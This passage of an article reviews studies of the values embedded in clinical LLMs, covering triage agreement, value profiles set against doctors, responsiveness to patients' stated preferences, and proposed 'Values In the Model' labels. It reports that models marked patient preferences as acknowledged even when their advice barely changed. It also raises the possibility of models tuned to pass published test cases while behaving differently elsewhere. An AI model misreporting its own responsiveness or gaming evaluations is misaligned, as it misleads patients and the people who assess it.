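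The proposal grew out of Kohane's work on triage, the decision about which patient to see first. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) describes a doctor with one free appointment and two patients, a 58-year-old with osteoporosis and high cholesterol and a 72-year-old with poorly controlled diabetes. Doctors may disagree about whom to see because they give different weight to urgency, the patient's remaining years of life and the cost of a possible hospital stay. Asking the patients would not help much, since each may want the appointment. Evidence about what a wider public considers fair is therefore more useful here than in the growth-hormone case, where the doctor can ask the boy how much he minds the injections.

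Kohane wants models to adapt to local values. When an audience member asked in 2025 whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, he answered that developers can and should tune models to reflect such differences, Harvard Magazine reported. He described plans to test models in rural India and in Chinese and American cities. Tuning models locally would be better than giving everyone the preferences of a few dozen contractors, but people in one place often disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 25 doctors based in the United States. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% support, so a model tuned to the majority view would go against at least three in ten of the doctors. In the Mount Sinai lecture, Kohane proposed addressing such disagreement by developing personal models that account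 for the patient, caretakers and doctors, and that can flag a case where the general rule does not fit.

A harder objection is that recorded choices can carry prejudice. Yu and colleagues warn that past utilities may "reflect pernicious societal biases". Suppose doctors in one region treat short boys more readily than equally short girls. A model tuned to their decisions would reproduce that disparity while matching local values very well. Owens and Bettelheim describe a real case with a similar cause, in which a widely used hospital algorithm was built around spending. It could pass over high-risk Black patients who had more chronic diseases and needed more care.

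Recording normative decisions as well as descriptive ones is a partial safeguard. If the region's doctors said that sex should make no difference, researchers could see that their practice fell short of their principles and tune the model to the latter. This fails when people endorse the prejudice, or when they give the answer they think researchers want to hear. Somebody then has to decide which recorded preferences a model may follow, and surveying more people would not settle the question. For example, a model trained on American doctors' decisions in 2015 would have learned to apply the kidney equation's race multiplier, which was normal practice until hospitals began to challenge it.

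## What have later experiments measured?

Tuning a model to the values of a region or a single doctor only helps if the model follows those values. In July 2024, Kohane tested whether three LLMs could learn his priorities from examples of his triage decisions. Later experiments compared models with panels of doctors and measured how much a model's advice changes when a patient says what they want.

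### Learning one doctor's priorities

Kohane had GPT-4o write 1,800 short descriptions of imaginary patients. He drew 200 pairs at random and decided which patient he would see first in each. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the same 200 pairs, three times each, in the role of an experienced clinician. Next, Kohane added 100 other pairs, with his decisions, to each model's instructions, told it to generalise from them, and had it judge the original 200 again. He did not retrain the models.

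He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Kohane and a model each picked the first patient half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so a kappa of 0.2 would mean they agreed on 60%.

Kohane devised the Alignment Compliance Index to score how well a model responded to the examples. The index is the sum of the change in the model's agreement with him and the change in its consistency across runs. For GPT-4o, the index is 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42.

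| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Kohane, before examples | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Agreement with Kohane, after examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Agreement between runs, before examples | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Agreement between runs, after examples | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Alignment Compliance Index | 0.42 | −0.34 | −0.37 |

After being given the examples, GPT-4o agreed with Kohane more and the other two models agreed with him less. Each condition had only three runs, and the changes were about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, so they are weak evidence about which model learns best. Kohane warns against using them to rank the models.

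The low consistency is more striking. A kappa near zero between runs means that a model gave almost unrelated answers when it was given the same 200 pairs twice. The model may have had no stable priorities on these cases, or lost track while working through a long file in a chat window.

The index can also mislead, because any kind of consistency raises it. In another test, Kohane told the models to prioritize the patient who would gain more quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. GPT-4o's three runs became identical and its index rose to 1.07, the highest in the study, but its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

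The models did better when one patient was clearly sicker. On 20 pairs drawn from groups whose illnesses clearly differed in severity, Claude agreed with Kohane every time. Kohane then changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain came first. Claude had not been told about the change, and its kappa unsurprisingly dropped to 0.31. But it stayed at 0.31 after Kohane supplied examples.

Kohane compared the models only with his own decisions, which is a narrow standard. He did not measure how often other doctors would have agreed with him, or how often he would have made the same decisions again. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested.

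Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, asked five commercial LLMs to compare simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using summaries of their glucose readings. They checked the models' rankings against the Glycemia Risk Index, a standard based on many clinicians' views of how bad different high and low readings are. Newer models came closer to the index than older ones. Some still weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the clinicians, a discrepancy hidden by the good overall agreement.

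### Inferring values from choices

Chandak and colleagues gave 25 doctors based in the United States a set of 50 dilemmas called VALUEPRISM. The set is designed to infer what a person or model values from what they choose, and it has no correct answers to check against. An LLM drafted the cases from published ones. Doctors rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed and edited nearly half of the 50 they kept.

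Each case offers two reasonable recommendations. The researchers tagged whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards four standard values in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a patient in a psychiatric emergency against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

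A tag counts as +1 if the option promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. For each value, the researchers subtract the second option's tag from the first's. They then assume that

log-odds of choosing the first option = sum of (weight of each value × difference in its tags)

In an invented example, releasing the patient is neutral on all four values, and a doctor gives autonomy a weight of 0.8, beneficence 0.5, nonmaleficence 0.3 and justice 0.2. The log-odds of holding the patient are 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.2, a probability of 45%. If the doctor's weight for autonomy were only 0.2, the probability would be 60%. The researchers instead start with the choices and the tags, and look for the weights that best reproduce the choices across all 50 cases.

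Finally, they convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%. This step enlarges the differences. In the example, the first doctor's weight for autonomy is 1.6 times the weight for beneficence, but the shares are 64% and 20%. The shares are useful for comparing decision-makers, but they do not literally measure how much of a decision rests on each value.

Chandak and colleagues gave each case ten times to each of 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all since succeeded by newer models. A typical model made the same choice at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent on dilemmas on which the doctors disagreed. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the responses still recommended one option. Most of the written answers also discussed values on both sides, so a patient could read a balanced account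 of the dilemma and still get the same advice as everyone else.

The comparison with the doctors is imperfect because each doctor answered each case only once. A doctor who saw the same case ten times might also choose the same way every time. The models' consistency matters because patients who all use one model will mostly get the same priorities, whereas patients who consult different doctors will get different ones. The variation among the 12 models was not significantly different from the variation among the doctors, but a patient usually has access to only one model.

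Eight of the twelve models had value profiles as close to the doctors' pooled profile as those of 95% of individual doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the pooled doctors, so the patient's wishes predicted these models' recommendations much less strongly.

Falling within the doctors' range is a fairly easy test to pass. The researchers estimated each doctor's profile from just 50 answers, and for 14 of the 25 doctors they could not distinguish the doctor's priorities from equal weighting. Some of the spread among doctors is therefore probably noise, which widens the range.

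The shares also depend on the tags, and doctors disagreed about those. When eight doctors tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, any two agreed on 59% of the labels. When the researchers recalculated the profiles with the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order for all four values. The models' ranking by distance from the doctors changed much less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. The finding that these three differ from the doctors is therefore more reliable than any claim about a particular model's top value.

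To check that the choices reflected more than wording, the researchers rewrote the value-laden sentences in each case and retested three models. Rewording the sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the original text was run again. Reversing their ethical meaning changed 23%, so the models were clearly responding to the content. But they still kept the same recommendation more than three-quarters of the time after the reversal, and the experiment does not show how often a doctor would have done so.

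The doctors were a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and worked unpaid for about an hour. They may not represent American doctors in general, and no patients took part. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 was among the four outliers, paid for part of the research.

### Responding to a patient's wishes

A default that differs from the patient's priorities would matter less if the patient could correct it by stating those priorities. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which also now have successors. The two cases came from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

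Each model received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a different sentence from the patient, such as a wish for the safest option even if it might help less. There were 104 trials in total. In each, the model gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive that recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. Basu had predicted whether the rating should rise or fall for eight of the 12 preferences.

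| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change, in points | Changes in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

Whenever the patient stated a preference, all four models marked a true-or-false field "true" to indicate that they had acknowledged it. This alone is weak evidence, because the instructions told them to take preferences into account and required them to fill in the field. The useful finding is that they marked it "true" even when the recommendation had hardly changed.

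Basu calls the changes modest. On his index, which divides each change by the scale's four-point range, they are 13% to 27% of the maximum. The paper's text also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which does not match the index and looks like the result of dividing by four twice.

Even the higher figures may understate how responsive the models were. A model can move four points only if it starts at one end of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 and could move at most two points in either direction, so its average of 1.1 was more than half the maximum. The averages also include four preferences, such as wanting to hear all the options, that Basu did not expect to affect aggressiveness. Statements about risk moved the ratings by about 1.2 points on average.

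It is also unclear how much the advice should have changed, since chest discomfort may need the same tests whether or not the patient likes taking risks. Basu had no doctors judge the recommendations, and the ratings came from the models themselves. The study used only two cases and ran each trial once, so it demonstrates a method better than it measures these four models.

Basu also tried six revisions to GPT-5.2's instructions on the heart case. Two of them, which had the model score each treatment against several criteria or first state its own default leanings, raised the number of changes in the predicted direction from four to five out of eight. Having it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average change. None of the effects was statistically significant.

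Differences in the instructions may explain why these shifts are smaller than those in the 2024 article, where GPT-4 changed sides completely from one letter to the next. Two of those letters had a set conclusion. In Basu's trials, the patient's sentence was one consideration among many, the model was still told to give evidence-based advice, and the advice shifted by about a point on a five-point scale. If a set task also has more effect than a stated preference in real products, the hospital or payer that writes a model's instructions will have much more influence over it than the patient who talks to it. No one in these studies tested both kinds of steering on the same model and case, so the size of the difference is unknown.

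### A label for values

Patients and doctors have more reason to want to know a model's priorities if they can't easily change them. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026), proposes a public "Values In the Model" (VIM) label for clinical AI tools. Kohane, the journal's editor-in-chief, led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

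The proposal came out of two meetings in Maine on Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE). At the first, in October 2023, fewer than 150 invited participants discussed questions such as whom medical AI should serve and who should pay for it, according to Harvard Medical School's *Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare*. They published general principles the following February. The second meeting, in September 2025, focused on a framework for testing the values of AI systems. Its supporters included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, Harvard Medical School reported.

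One of the paper's examples is a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the paper, reports that 53% of the clinicians asked put preventing harm first and 47% put her autonomy first. Fourteen LLMs also disagreed with one another. A hospital could not tell from the models' accuracy scores which ones would recommend the tube.

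For part of a VIM label, the developer would state whether the tool was built to favor a particular side, for example by recommending more procedures for a hospital that earns a fee for each one. The rest would come from testing the tool on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists and others would answer the same cases, and the label would report how often the tool sided with the majority of each group. A doctor might then learn that a payer's tool usually agrees with insurers when insurers and patients disagree. The label would also separate values about dividing money and resources from values about the care of an individual patient.

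Reporting a model's agreement with each group requires only people's choices, whereas naming its top value relies on the tags that the VALUEPRISM doctors could not agree on. But VALUEPRISM has answers only from doctors in one country, and the library that the label requires would have to include many more kinds of people. Basu describes his results as a prototype of what a label might contain. They suggest that one score per model would be too crude, since GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient. With only one case from each specialty, though, the difference could be due to the patients rather than the specialties.

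According to Basu, the RAISE group concluded that no existing organisation has the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics to maintain the labels. Any organisation that did so would have to keep replacing the test cases, because published ones tend to enter the training data of later models. A developer could then produce a model that gives popular answers on the test and behaves differently elsewhere. The summary of the proposal mentions a partial remedy called MEDLOG, a system for logging what AI tools do in actual care.

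Customisation also makes labelling difficult. A label based on tests of GPT-5.2 would be little help in judging an insurer's tool built on GPT-5.2 with instructions to look for grounds to refuse. Testers would need to test the finished product, with its instructions in place, and repeat the tests whenever the insurer changed the instructions or the developer updated the model.

American regulation has meanwhile moved away from disclosure. From January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including who paid for it, its training data and its known risks. On 26 October 2026 the federal health department finalised a rule that drops this requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The government is therefore unlikely to require developers to publish their tools'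 values soon. For now, VIM labels would probably depend on developers who volunteer them, or on hospitals that refuse to buy a tool without one.
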